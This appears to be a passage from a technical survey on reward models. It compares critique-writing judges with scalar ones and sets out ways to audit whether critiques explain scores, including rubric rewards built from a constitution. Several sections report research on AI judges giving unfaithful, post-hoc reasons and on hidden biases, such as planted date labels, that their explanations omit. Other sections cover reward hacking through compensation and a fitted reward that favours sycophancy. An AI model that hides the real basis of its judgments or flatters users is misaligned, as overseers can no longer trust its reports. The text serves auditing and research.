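Generative models lead on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, while the Skywork scalar model leads clearly on RewardBench. Size doesn't explain Skywork's lead, because ArmoRM, the other scalar model, also beats the generative STEP-GRM on RewardBench at the same size of 8 billion parameters. Models lose points on RM-Bench when style sways their scores, which may be why the two scalar models do so much worse on it.

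The advantage of generative reward models on RM-Bench comes almost entirely from maths and code. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that Skywork, a scalar model, scores 59.2 on maths and 56.6 on code, while their own best model scores 95.5 and 84.4. The chat scores are much closer, at 71.8 for Skywork and 74.9 for their model, and Skywork is slightly ahead on safety, at 94.3 against 93.6. Writing out the steps helps a judge find a wrong price or a bug. It seems to help much less in judging whether a response is safe or pleasant to read, and developers most often depend on preference labels for those judgments.

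Writing a critique doesn't guarantee a high score on JudgeBench either. The 8-billion-parameter RewardAnything model, which reads a principle along with the responses, scores 62.6, about the same as Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar model at 62.5. GPT-4o, used as a judge without special training, scores 59.8.

These comparisons also mix old and new models. The scalar models in the table date from 2024, while the strongest generative ones use newer language models that were already better at maths. Neither comparison includes the newer Skywork scalar models that Fein and colleagues tested for bias. A Skywork model with the same name scores 70.5 on RM-Bench in one comparison and 67.3 in the other, perhaps because the model versions or test settings differed, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little.

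Ankner and colleagues ran a fairer test by training scalar and critique-writing reward models from the same Llama 3 models on the same preference data. Writing critiques raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion. On chat and safety, the small model with critiques beat the large model without them.

Mahan and colleagues found that the advantage appeared mainly on unfamiliar data. They trained several judges on UltraInteract, a collection of maths, code and logic problems. On new pairs from the same collection, the scalar model was about 94% accurate and the best model with written reasoning 90.2%. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the scalar model did worse than chance, while the one with written reasoning reached 87.2%. Policy optimization also takes a reward model away from its training data, so there is good reason to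 expect critiques to help there.

### Do more accurate judges train better policies?

Raychev and colleagues trained some judges of creative writing to reason before giving a verdict and others to give only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of story pairs. But policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight settings. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons.

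This evidence against written reasoning has several weaknesses. The researchers trained the reasoning judges with GRPO but trained the answer-only judges to imitate the correct verdicts directly, so the training method may explain part of the difference. A third model, also an answer-only judge from the same model family, rated the finished policies. Another judge compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the policies trained by answer-only judges in 42 cases, barely more than half. The stories also lacked variety despite their high ratings. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained by the answer-only judge began with the same line.

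The experiment does show that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. One reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate partway through its training and 82.3% accurate later, but the earlier version produced the better policy. The worry for an auditor is that developers will see results like these and choose the answer-only judge, which leaves no critique to inspect.

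The quality of the critiques may matter more than whether the judge writes them. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained one policy with a version of their 30-billion-parameter judge that had learned from verdicts alone, and another with a version that had also learned from human reasons. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, a test of open-ended responses, the first policy scored 62.0% and the second 69.1%. Both judges wrote reasons before their verdicts, so the comparison doesn't show whether either would have beaten a scalar model.

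### The cost of writing critiques

A training run that scores one million responses would be modest, since Bai and colleagues had about 1.3 million prompts for policy optimization. If the reward model writes a 500-token critique of each response, it generates 500 million tokens. A scalar model scores each response in a single pass through the network, without generating any tokens.

If a prompt and response together have 500 tokens, writing a 500-token critique only about doubles the computation, because a language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token it reads or writes. The delay is a bigger problem. The model can read 500 tokens at once but usually has to write them one at a time, so the critique takes about 500 steps in sequence. Developers can generate many critiques in parallel, but a response can't affect the policy until its own critique is finished.

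Judges that compare responses can require much more computation. Many training methods sample a group of responses to each prompt, and a group of eight contains 28 pairs. Judging every pair in both orders takes 56 critiques. One million responses in groups of eight would therefore take 7 million critiques, or 3.5 billion tokens at 500 tokens per critique. Comparing each response with a single reference in both orders would take 2 million critiques and one billion tokens.

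Averaging several critiques multiplies the cost again. Zhang and colleagues usually averaged 32 per solution, which for one million responses would mean 16 billion tokens. The gain in accuracy is often small:

- Mahan and colleagues gained between 1.6 and 4.9 percentage points by taking a majority vote over 32 samples.
- Ankner and colleagues averaged up to 16 critiques and gained at most 0.7 points, only on reasoning problems. It didn't help them choose better responses on a test of open-ended requests.
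- Lee and colleagues found that averaging several rationales made their judge agree less often with human labels.

If critiques of the same pair made independent mistakes, a judge that is right 70% of the time would be right about 99% of the time after 32 votes. The actual gains are much smaller, so the critiques must usually share their mistakes.

Averaging also makes the record harder to read. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a solution with an algebra mistake receives an average score of 0.438. If each of the 32 critiques produced a score near 0 or 1, about 14 accepted the solution and 18 rejected it. To learn why the score was 0.438, the auditor has to read all 32 explanations together, many of which contradict each other.

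A developer can avoid most of these drawbacks during policy optimization by training a scalar model on the judge's scores, but doing so discards the written reasons again.

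## Checking whether the written critique explains the reward

A critique of the $42 solution to the cable-package problem might correctly object to the $8 price even if the solution scored low because of its length.

An auditor therefore needs to check three properties of a critique separately.

| Property | How to test it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The critique is correct | Check its claims against the prompt and the responses | Whether those claims affected the score |
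| It matches human reasons | Compare it with reasons from people who judged the same responses | Whether those reasons affected the score |
| It is faithful, meaning that its stated reasons determined the score | Change the critique, or a feature of the response, and see whether the score moves | Whether the reasons are good ones |

A critique can have any one of these properties without the others. For example, if a judge always prefers bulleted answers and its critiques state this preference, the critiques are faithful, although few people would accept the reason.

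### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

In an example from Wang, Wang and colleagues, a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It picks the better answer but writes that both are factually correct. The human reviewer found historical errors in the losing answer, such as blaming the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness. A developer who checked only the verdict would count this judgment as correct.

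Judges often reach the correct verdict with a flawed critique. The researchers tested several judges on HelpSteer3, a data set in which people explained their preferences in writing. Flawed critiques accompanied 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44.2% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. But on maths problems, models rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

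Guessing probably explains much of the difference, because a comparison has only two possible verdicts. Suppose a judge finds the real problem in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses.

In this study, a critique with no false statements still counted as flawed if it raised only minor points and missed the main human objection. The researchers relied on human critiques because asking a model to check a critique directly worked badly. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% correctly without a human critique and 92% when it compared the main points with a human one. GPT-5 mini improved from 49% to 86%. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough that an auditor without human critiques should check some critiques by hand.

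*R-Align* (2026) uses a stricter score that gives a judge credit only if both its verdict and its rationale are right. The rationale has to name the specific facts that decide the comparison, such as an error or a safety violation.

### Rationale consistency

Wang, Liu and colleagues measure how well a judge's reasons match human ones. They use GPT-5 to split the human explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate points, dropping vague or repeated ones, and keep examples with three to seven points. The judge lists its own reasons before giving a verdict. Another model then scores, from 0 to 1, how well each of the judge's reasons matches each human reason.

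Rationale consistency is the average share of human reasons that the judge recovers:

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|H_k|}\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $H_k$ is the list of human reasons for example $k$, and $s_{ij}$ is the match between human reason $i$ and the judge's reason $j$. The matching $\pi$ may use each reason only once. Without this rule, a judge could get credit for several different human reasons by writing "B follows the request more closely".

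In one example, a user asks for powerful ads for a product called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress and a limit of 100 characters. Response A offers four ads with hashtags, and Response B offers three labelled options. The human expert prefers B and makes four points:

- A never mentions the name "Tips".
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit the ads.
- A breaks the character limit. (Its first ad has 119 characters.)
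- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 both choose B. The reasons shown for o3-mini are that B labels its ads "Under 100 Characters", uses emoji and separates the options clearly. None of these matches a human point, so o3-mini scores 0 out of 4. The critique from the larger o3 covers the missing name, the broken limit and the fact that B leaves out playing in advance, so it scores 3 out of 4.

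Two of o3-mini's reasons are true, since B does carry that label and does separate its options, but o3-mini failed to check whether the ads met the limit. If it did choose B for its label and emoji, its list is still a faithful report of its reasons. The score of 0 shows that o3-mini judged the ads differently from the expert, but doesn't show that it misreported its reasons.

The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. Part of the shortfall comes from the test, which limited every judge to a fixed number of reasons, such as five, while some human lists have seven. Two people would also be unlikely to write identical lists. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing judges than as an absolute score. For example, o3 and o3-mini gave about equally accurate verdicts, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

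### What training on verdicts does to the reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained two versions of the same judge. They rewarded one for correct verdicts alone, and the other only for correct verdicts with human-like reasons.

| Judge | Consistency on HelpSteer3 | Consistency on creative writing | Reasons that only praise one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.24 | 17.8% |
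| Trained on verdicts only | 0.21 | 0.17 | 62.0% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.05% |

Outcome-only training improved the judge's verdicts but made its reasons worse. The judge increasingly wrote things like "Response B is more detailed" instead of pointing to an error. One-sided praise more than tripled, which Wang, Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the model often picks a winner first and then praises it. That explanation is plausible, but a judge could also compare the responses properly without writing the comparison down, since outcome-only training doesn't reward it for writing one.

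Rewarding reasons reversed the decline, but most of the improvement didn't carry over to creative writing, where consistency ended only slightly higher than before training. The judge seems to have learned more from the human critiques about what HelpSteer3's annotators look for than about how to judge writing in general.

The reward for reasons also depends on their order. At each matching reason, the researchers calculate the share of reasons so far that match, then add up these shares and divide by the number of human reasons. If o3's three matching reasons came first in its list, it would earn $(1+1+1)/4 = 0.75$. If two irrelevant reasons came before them, it would earn $(1/3+2/4+3/5)/4$, or about 0.36. Irrelevant reasons at the end don't lower the reward, so it doesn't discourage a judge from padding its list.

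When the researchers also rewarded the reasons alone, the model produced verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. This could happen because the model could earn the full reward by writing what a human would write, whichever response it chose. Human-like reasons are therefore not proof of faithfulness.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". Elsewhere in AI safety, the term usually means that a model behaves well during training to protect its own goals. Their experiments don't test for that intention, and o3-mini's poor reasons in the advertising example don't suggest it.

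### Checking one criterion at a time

Chen and colleagues found the same decline in a judge that compares responses on several criteria before choosing a winner. They measured how often its verdicts on individual criteria agreed with human feedback, counting only criteria that matched a human one.

| Judge | Correct final verdicts | Correct verdicts on single criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.75% | 58.62% |
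| Trained on final verdicts only | 74.93% | 54.28% |
| STEP-GRM without the single-criterion checker | 75.56% | 56.45% |
| Full STEP-GRM | 76.68% | 65.75% |

A judge trained only on final verdicts can choose response A and then write a critique that rates A higher on every criterion. If the label also favours A, the judge gets the full reward even if B was clearly better on one criterion.

STEP-GRM discourages this with a separate 4-billion-parameter checker. The researchers had a much larger model write structured evaluations, then split them into individual questions. Each question contains the prompt, both responses and one criterion, and the checker learns to answer A, B or tie. The checker isn't given the judge's final verdict or the judge's verdicts on other criteria, so it can't just favor the response the judge chose overall. They also froze the checker before training the judge,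 so that it couldn't gradually adapt to the judge.

The judge earns up to one point for its final verdict and up to one for agreeing with the checker. Suppose it correctly chooses A and says that A won on all four criteria, but the checker gives two to A and one to B and calls the fourth a tie. The judge earns 1 for the verdict and 0.5 for the criteria. If it had reported the same results as the checker and still chosen A, it would have earned 2.

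STEP-GRM also uses reference criteria during training to teach the judge what to look for. Accuracy on single criteria was still 63.37% without the reference criteria, but 56.45% without the checker. The checker therefore accounts for most of the improvement in this accuracy, while the reference criteria mainly helped the judge choose criteria that people had also used.

The finished judge works without the checker, so an auditor can't assume it remains accurate on new kinds of responses. Even accurate verdicts on the criteria may not determine the winner. If the verdicts favor A on three of four criteria, an auditor could change two of those three to B and see whether the final choice changes.

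### Making a few human critiques go further

RM-NLHF, a method by Wang, Wang and colleagues, gives a judge one point for a correct verdict and a bonus if its main arguments overlap enough with those in a human critique. Most preference data sets don't include human critiques, so their scalar model, MetaRM, predicts the bonus when there isn't one.

The researchers had to keep retraining MetaRM as the judge changed, because a fixed version became less accurate during the run. Giving the bonus to pairs with human critiques and not to the others worked worse than using no bonus. The researchers think the two kinds of reward conflicted.

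The judge trained this way wrote more varied critiques, using 4,436 different adjectives and verbs compared with 1,633 for a judge trained only on verdicts. It used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, while the other judge used "comprehensive" and "clear" more.

*EnGRICH* starts from 12,000 pairs with human critiques and extends what it learns to 48,000 pairs that have only labels. One component writes a list of key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. Another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points, the critique's score is

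$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique that matches two of four points and omits the other two scores $4/6$, or 0.67. If it gets one of those two wrong instead of omitting it, the score falls to $4/7$, or 0.57. The score counts only if the judge's verdict is also correct.

When every attempt at judging a pair reaches the wrong verdict, the judge is told which points it missed or misstated and tries again. The instructions don't reveal the correct verdict, since the judge could then just switch its answer.

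With the full method, 17.1% of a 12-billion-parameter judge's correct verdicts came with an unreliable critique, compared with 25.8% without the reward for key points. An auditor can also read the lists of key points to see why a critique earned its reward during training, which MetaRM's scalar prediction does not allow.

The four studies of how judges' reasons get worse or improve are not fully independent. All four teams used human explanations from HelpSteer3 and had language models compare them with the judges' reasons. Three of the teams also include researchers from Alibaba. The results agree well, but they may partly reflect the habits of one group of annotators.

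### Why human-like reasons may still be unfaithful

Human reasons are worth matching because they often lead to better judgments. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,147 difficult pairs and found that they were 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written criteria than with their own.

However, comparing a critique with human reasons examines only the text. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model that reads only text can't distinguish genuine reasoning from a justification written afterwards. Training on human critiques could make the two harder for people to tell apart as well, because a judge that has learned to write like an expert will sound convincing whether or not its score depends on what it wrote.

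A critique is faithful only if the score depends on it and it doesn't hide what led the judge to write it. Suppose a judge favors long responses, praises them for their "depth" and bases its score on that praise. Editing the praise would change the score, so the critique would pass an editing test even though length was the real cause. An auditor can look for hidden causes by changing the response or the information around it.

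### Planting an irrelevant cue

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added false labels to pairs of responses. For example, they told the judge that one response was from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the labels. They measured how much more often the judge chose the first response when it had the favoured label, and how often the judge's explanation mentioned the label. Each test used 100 pairs of factual answers or 100 pairs of creative texts.

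| Judge | Label | Type of text | Shift in verdicts (points) | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Recent or old | Factual | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Recent or old | Creative | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | Recent or old | Factual | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | Educated or uneducated author | Creative | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | Black or white author | Factual | −3 | 46% |

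Claude 3 Haiku's choices depended heavily on the date, but the date never appeared in its explanations. The author's ethnicity often appeared in Qwen3's explanations, although it had almost no overall effect on Qwen3's choices. An auditor who searched the explanations for suspicious words would have missed the bias in Haiku and might have wrongly concluded that Qwen3 was biased.

If a label changes the verdict in 30 of 100 pairs, a faithful judge doesn't need to mention it in the other 70, so it would be better to count mentions only in the pairs where swapping the labels changed the verdict. A judge that never mentions the label would still have a mention rate of zero.

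The six judges are older models, and the researchers asked them for the verdict before the reason, so the explanations couldn't have influenced the verdicts. In a reward model that writes its critique first, the critique might influence the verdict. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026), the answers of 15 reasoning models followed a planted preference between 43% and 58% of the time, depending on the wording and placement of the cue.

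*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five small open judges on pairs of summaries. In most tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in substance. The researchers labelled the summaries with the wrong sources, asked for a verdict and then revealed the correct labels. The judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time.

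Asking the judges to first consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency barely helped, and it made them more vulnerable to padding. When the researchers added redundant text to one summary, its share of the verdicts rose by 9 to 14 percentage points with this prompt and by 4 to 11 without it. The list of criteria apparently gave the judges more ways to justify choosing a longer text.

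A stricter procedure worked much better. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting supporting passages, and then scored the summaries from those notes, which it could not change. Verdict reversals fell to between 5% and 22%, and padding changed the outcome by at most 2 points.

The procedure also led to more ties, which leave a judge with less to reverse. But judges using the ordinary list of criteria also declared ties often when they saw no labels, and they still reversed about 80% of their verdicts after the labels were revealed. Ties therefore can't explain the whole improvement. Tapwal and colleagues didn't report confidence intervals. They describe resistance to irrelevant cues as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

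The printed prompt for the stricter procedure still includes the summaries and their labels, so the judge could ignore the instruction to use only its notes. A developer could enforce the rule by giving the notes to a separate scorer that never sees the responses. The score would then depend only on the notes, although a hidden bias could still affect how the judge wrote them.

### Editing, removing and swapping the critique

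An auditor can test whether the score depends on the critique by changing the critique while keeping the prompt and response fixed. For the $42 solution, the auditor could edit the critique to say that $8 is the correct price and the solution is right, then run the model again. If the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.0015 to nearly 1, the score depends strongly on the critique. If it barely changes, the model may be scoring the solution directly, or it may have detected that the edited critique is wrong. The auditor should therefore try several edits, including ones that replace a false claim with a true one.

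*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) reports a swap of this kind on a reward model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words. Changing one criterion in the model's instructions moved its preference by an average of 4.58 on the log-odds scale. The researchers then restored the original instructions but inserted the reasoning the model had produced under the changed ones. The preference still moved by 2.75, enough to turn an even choice into a 94% preference.

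The test on 398 pairs gives good evidence that the reasoning affects the verdict. But nobody can read the reasoning, so it can't serve as an explanation. An auditor needs a critique that people can read and that affects the score.

Removing the critique is simpler, but an unchanged verdict is poor evidence that the critique was unfaithful. A judge may reach the same verdict with and without a critique because the pair is easy. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning on questions where they had strong beliefs, while unfaithful reasoning was more common where their beliefs were weak.

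Removing the critique can also change the score simply because the model expects text there. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can choose not to act, found that this format effect dominated the results when researchers altered or removed the reasoning. Suppose a judge gives the $42 solution a 70% chance of being correct with no critique, 20% after a paragraph of irrelevant filler, and 15% after the real critique. Removing the critique changes the score by 55 percentage points, but only 5 depend on its content. An auditor should therefore always compare the real critique with a filler paragraph.

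The position of one sentence can affect the results of such tests. *CRoS* (2026) describes taking a sentence that reveals the answer and adding it at different points in a model's reasoning, without changing the other steps. Depending on where the sentence was, faithfulness scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 in a test that cuts the reasoning short, and from 0.36 to 0.54 in a test that inserts mistakes. Many critiques name the winner first, so a test that cuts them short would make the rest look unimportant.

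*RFEval* (2026) adds a consistency requirement, which guards against some accidental changes. It counts reasoning as faithful only if editing it affects the output that follows and the model's reasoning and answer are consistent with each other both before and after the edit. A judge that reads an edited critique favouring B and then chooses A without explaining why would fail.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also change its answer and see what reasoning it gives. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers steered models towards wrong answers, then used another model to check whether the reasoning contained false statements and whether the conclusion followed from it. If a judge invents a flaw to support a verdict that researchers imposed, an auditor has good reason to doubt its other critiques.

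*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) looks for where in the network a judge's verdict becomes fixed. The researchers ran each judge on the same pair of answers in both orders, copied its internal state at one layer from the swapped run into the original run, and checked whether the verdict changed. They repeated this at ten depths, using 8 to 12 pairs per judge. The method locates the decision within the network at the moment of the verdict. To learn whether the verdict was fixed before the judge wrote its critique, an auditor would have to make a similar change before the critique begins.

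Using these tests as training rewards has had discouraging results so far. *CRoS* reports that rewards based on cutting reasoning short led models to write less useful reasoning, while rewards based on inserted mistakes made them correct themselves less. In *Why2Speak*, a reward for faithfulness didn't improve the dependence it targeted. A model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of reasoning but not its content. Developers would do better to keep these tests for auditing until researchers find a more reliable reward.

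### Is an unfaithful critique still useful?

A critique can be useful even if it had no effect on the score. An auditor can check its claims against the response, and a correct objection to a high-scoring solution reveals a scoring mistake. Critiques can also improve responses. Wang, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite answers using only a judge's critiques. On a programming test, the rewritten answers scored 87.2% when the judge was trained on human reasons and 82.3% when it was trained only on verdicts. Critiques from *EnGRICH* also led to larger improvements than those from the other training methods when two different models used them to revise responses.

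But outcome-only training reduces this benefit. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that it increased the share of reasons that nobody could confirm or refute from the responses. The judge also replaced specific observations with phrases such as "the code has a logical error". Because the judge didn't say where the error was, a reader has to look for it to check the claim.

True claims can also support the wrong choice. In the advertising example, a judge that preferred A could truthfully write that A included the idea of playing in advance and B didn't, without mentioning the missing product name or the broken character limit. An auditor needs to look for important omissions as well as false statements.

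The policy learns from the judge's score, not its critique. If a judge gives longer responses higher scores but writes accurate critiques about factual errors, the policy will learn to write longer responses. An auditor could verify thousands of those critiques without discovering that the judge rewards length.

An auditor can test a specific critique. If the judge attributes a low score to the $8 price, the auditor can correct the price and the final answer, leave the rest of the solution unchanged, and score it again. A large rise in the score supports the judge's explanation, while little or no change suggests that something else kept the score low. *RewardExplainer* tested its explanations of scalar models in much the same way, and more than half of them failed.

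## Rewards built from separately scored criteria

An auditor who has a rubric's criterion scores and the formula that combines them can recompute the reward and see how much each criterion contributed, which no critique can guarantee. It is still hard to check the criterion scores, which usually come from a language model, and to account for anything people value that the rubric omits.

### How a weighted sum works

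Gunjal, Wang and colleagues use the standard formula in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025):

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion.

Suppose a developer scores two solutions to the cable-package problem on three criteria. The first gives the right answer, $34, in one line with no explanation. The second gives the wrong answer, $42, but explains every step and is clearly laid out.

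| Criterion | Weight | Points for the $34 solution | Points for the $42 solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer is correct | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The solution explains each step | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The layout is clear | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 5 (reward 0.56) | 4 (reward 0.44) |

The right solution wins by one point because of correctness, the only criterion in its favour. If the developer lowers the weight on correctness from 5 to 3, the wrong solution wins by 0.57 to 0.43. The developer can calculate this before training starts.

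Bad weights are easy to choose. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If correctness is essential, explanation important and layout optional, a correct solution with no explanation and a poor layout ties with an incorrect one that is well explained and well laid out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this problem compensation. A response that fails a critical criterion can make up the lost reward on easier ones, and a policy can exploit this. One alternative is to treat several criteria as a single item that earns points only if the response meets all of them.

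*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) distinguishes the weights from the rule that turns each verdict into a number, and both choices are hidden in the total. Some developers replace the yes or no with the judge's probability that the response meets the criterion. If the judge were only 70% sure that $34 was correct, and certain about everything else, the right solution would earn 3.5 points and lose, even with the same weights. The audit trail therefore needs to include this rule as well as the weights.

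### From safety rules to rubrics for each prompt

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), by Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an early version of this approach for safety training. The method breaks a safety policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticizes the user's morals." A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and a weighted sum turns the probabilities into a reward.

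Earlier methods had turned such rules into labels for training a reward model. Mu and colleagues applied the rules directly during policy optimization because they thought that process could lose part of the specification. In one of their experiments, loose instructions also led some human annotators to favour responses to self-harm requests that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions.

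"Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety" fitted the criteria's weights to artificial examples ranked according to a safety policy. Its model scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety feedback and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful.

However, they added the rule-based score to the output of an ordinary scalar reward model. If a refusal earned 1.5 points from the rules and 0.8 from the scalar model, an auditor could break down the 1.5 but not the 0.8.

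In 2025, Dineen and colleagues' QA-LIGN applied a similar idea to a constitution by breaking its principles into questions about each response. Gunjal and colleagues went further and used a different rubric for every prompt. They had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, guided by a reference answer. Policies trained with one general list of criteria for all prompts did worse.

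Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing a judge all the criteria and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, rather than by using the weighted sum. On 1,000 medical conversations from the HealthBench test, a policy trained this way scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% when the judge had no criteria. They acknowledge that the weighted sum is easier to interpret but say it can be brittle. A developer may therefore prefer the single rating, in which case an auditor can learn what the judge was supposed to consider but not how much each criterion counted.

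### Turning Claude's constitution into 329 criteria

The most detailed attempt to make a whole constitution into a readable reward comes from Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*. They started from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 turned it into 329 criteria, each with a definition, a scoring scale, grading notes and a quotation from the source.
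2. Language models graded sample responses repeatedly, and other models rewrote criteria that produced inconsistent or mistaken scores.
3. The model that the researchers planned to train scored several candidate responses to each prompt on the criteria. It also ranked the candidates after reading the full constitution.
4. A linear model found the weights that best predicted the rankings from the scores.

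One criterion measures whether a response holds firm when a user argues cleverly for crossing one of the constitution's absolute limits. A response scores 0 if it holds firm, 1 if it concedes some ground, and 2 if it crosses the limit or comes close. Higher scores are worse, so the criterion's weight in the reward should be negative.

The experiments used 89 of the 329 criteria, mainly because the others hardly varied among the responses. The researchers fitted the weights with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that handles rankings of more than two responses. The ranking model had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, but the fitting used only the rankings, so the written reasons were lost here as well. The resulting weights summarize which measured behaviours went with a higher rank.

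Gaebler and colleagues ran the whole process separately for Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. They then changed selected weights and fine-tuned each model on the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt. Giving more weight to conservative arguments and less to liberal ones moved all three models to the right, even on subjects left out of training, such as abortion and guns. On prompts chosen because helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, giving more weight to helpfulness made the models more helpful and also more harmful.

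The controls were largely but not completely independent. Some models that had been pushed to the political right became more liberal when helpfulness was given more weight.

### A mistake that shows up in the weights

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, and Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS were all given it when they ranked the responses. Yet Gaebler and colleagues fitted a positive weight on sycophancy to Gemma's rankings, so the reward would have encouraged it. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

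Because sycophancy has its own criterion, an auditor only has to read the weights to see whether the reward favors it. With a scalar model trained on the same rankings, the auditor would have had to suspect sycophancy and build a test for it. To score sycophancy, the grader compares the response with a new response to the same request with the user's opinion removed. Praise alone doesn't show sycophancy, since the work may deserve it.

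The researchers corrected the reward by penalizing both sycophancy and its opposite, disagreeing with users to seem independent. They then asked the trained models to rate the same text for a user who liked it and for one who didn't. The stronger the penalty, the smaller the difference between the two ratings, even for arguments, which the models hadn't seen in training. Some difference remained, partly because the sycophancy scores were imprecise.

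They also tried a general safeguard that prevents any undesirable behaviour from getting a positive weight and any desirable one from getting a negative weight. The results were similar.

Individual weights need careful interpretation because the fit had to estimate 89 of them from 800 rankings. If sycophantic responses also tend to be warm, the rankings may not show how much each trait contributed. A positive weight on sycophancy is a good reason to investigate and correct the reward, but its exact size is a less reliable measure of Gemma's preference for sycophancy.

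### What happened when the labels were biased

Gaebler and colleagues also tested whether a rubric would pass on a bias they had added to the labels. A model had to choose between a job held mostly by women and one held mostly by men, and recommend it to a person. The researchers varied only the person's name and pronouns. They then reversed a growing share of the labels that went against gender stereotypes, until every label favoured the stereotypical job.

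Policies trained with ordinary neural reward models recommended stereotypical jobs much more often. They also began to recommend films by gender, although the biased labels were only about jobs. Policies trained with the rubric changed little.

The rubric resisted the bias because its criteria could barely represent it. One criterion measures whether a model treats people differently because of their gender, but not which gender benefits. A positive weight on it couldn't specifically favour giving women the jobs that women usually hold.

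The comparison wasn't entirely even. The neural reward models trained on 400 job labels, while the rubric's weights came from 200 of those labels plus 600 unaltered rankings from other tasks. The unaltered rankings may have diluted the bias.

The experiment covers only bias transmitted from the labels, so it doesn't show that rubric rewards are unbiased in general. If the language model that scores "care for the user's situation" gives higher scores to stereotypical advice, the bias enters through those scores, and changing the labels won't remove it.

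The researchers chose the best response from a fixed set and fine-tuned on it. With policy optimization, the weights might control behaviour less predictably, because training might find responses that score well for the wrong reasons. The rubric also can't control behaviour it leaves out. Penalizing one behaviour could push training towards an omitted one, much as the length penalty tested by Lamparth and colleagues made responses more confident.

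The method also requires a lot of grading. Scoring one million responses on 89 criteria takes 89 million grades, and three of the criteria need a new response for comparison.

### What stays hidden in each criterion score

The sum of the scores is easy to check, but a language model still assigns each score. A reader might see from the record that a response scored 0 for sycophancy but not know whether the grader was right.

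Mu and colleagues found that grading accuracy depends heavily on the model used as the grader. On responses they had labelled by hand, the smallest model classified propositions correctly 44% of the time and the largest 94%. Even at 94%, if errors were independent, a response judged on ten propositions would have all ten classified correctly only about half the time.

Gaebler and colleagues asked their graders to explain their scores and cite evidence from each response. They published the explanations with the scores, rankings and weights, so outsiders can check far more of this reward than of a typical one. But the explanations are critiques, and an auditor has the same reasons as with other critiques to doubt that they determined the scores.

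Two graders may also understand the same criterion differently. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues had seven language models score answers from a maths site and a programming site on the same criteria. The models' scores predicted about equally well which answers people had rewarded. But on individual criteria, the other models' rankings often agreed little with the strongest model's, with typical correlations between 0.16 and 0.59.

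After a developer changes the grader, an auditor can't assume that the score for a criterion such as "clear argument" still measures the same thing. The total score may predict people's choices about as well as before, even though the recorded credit has shifted from some criteria to others.

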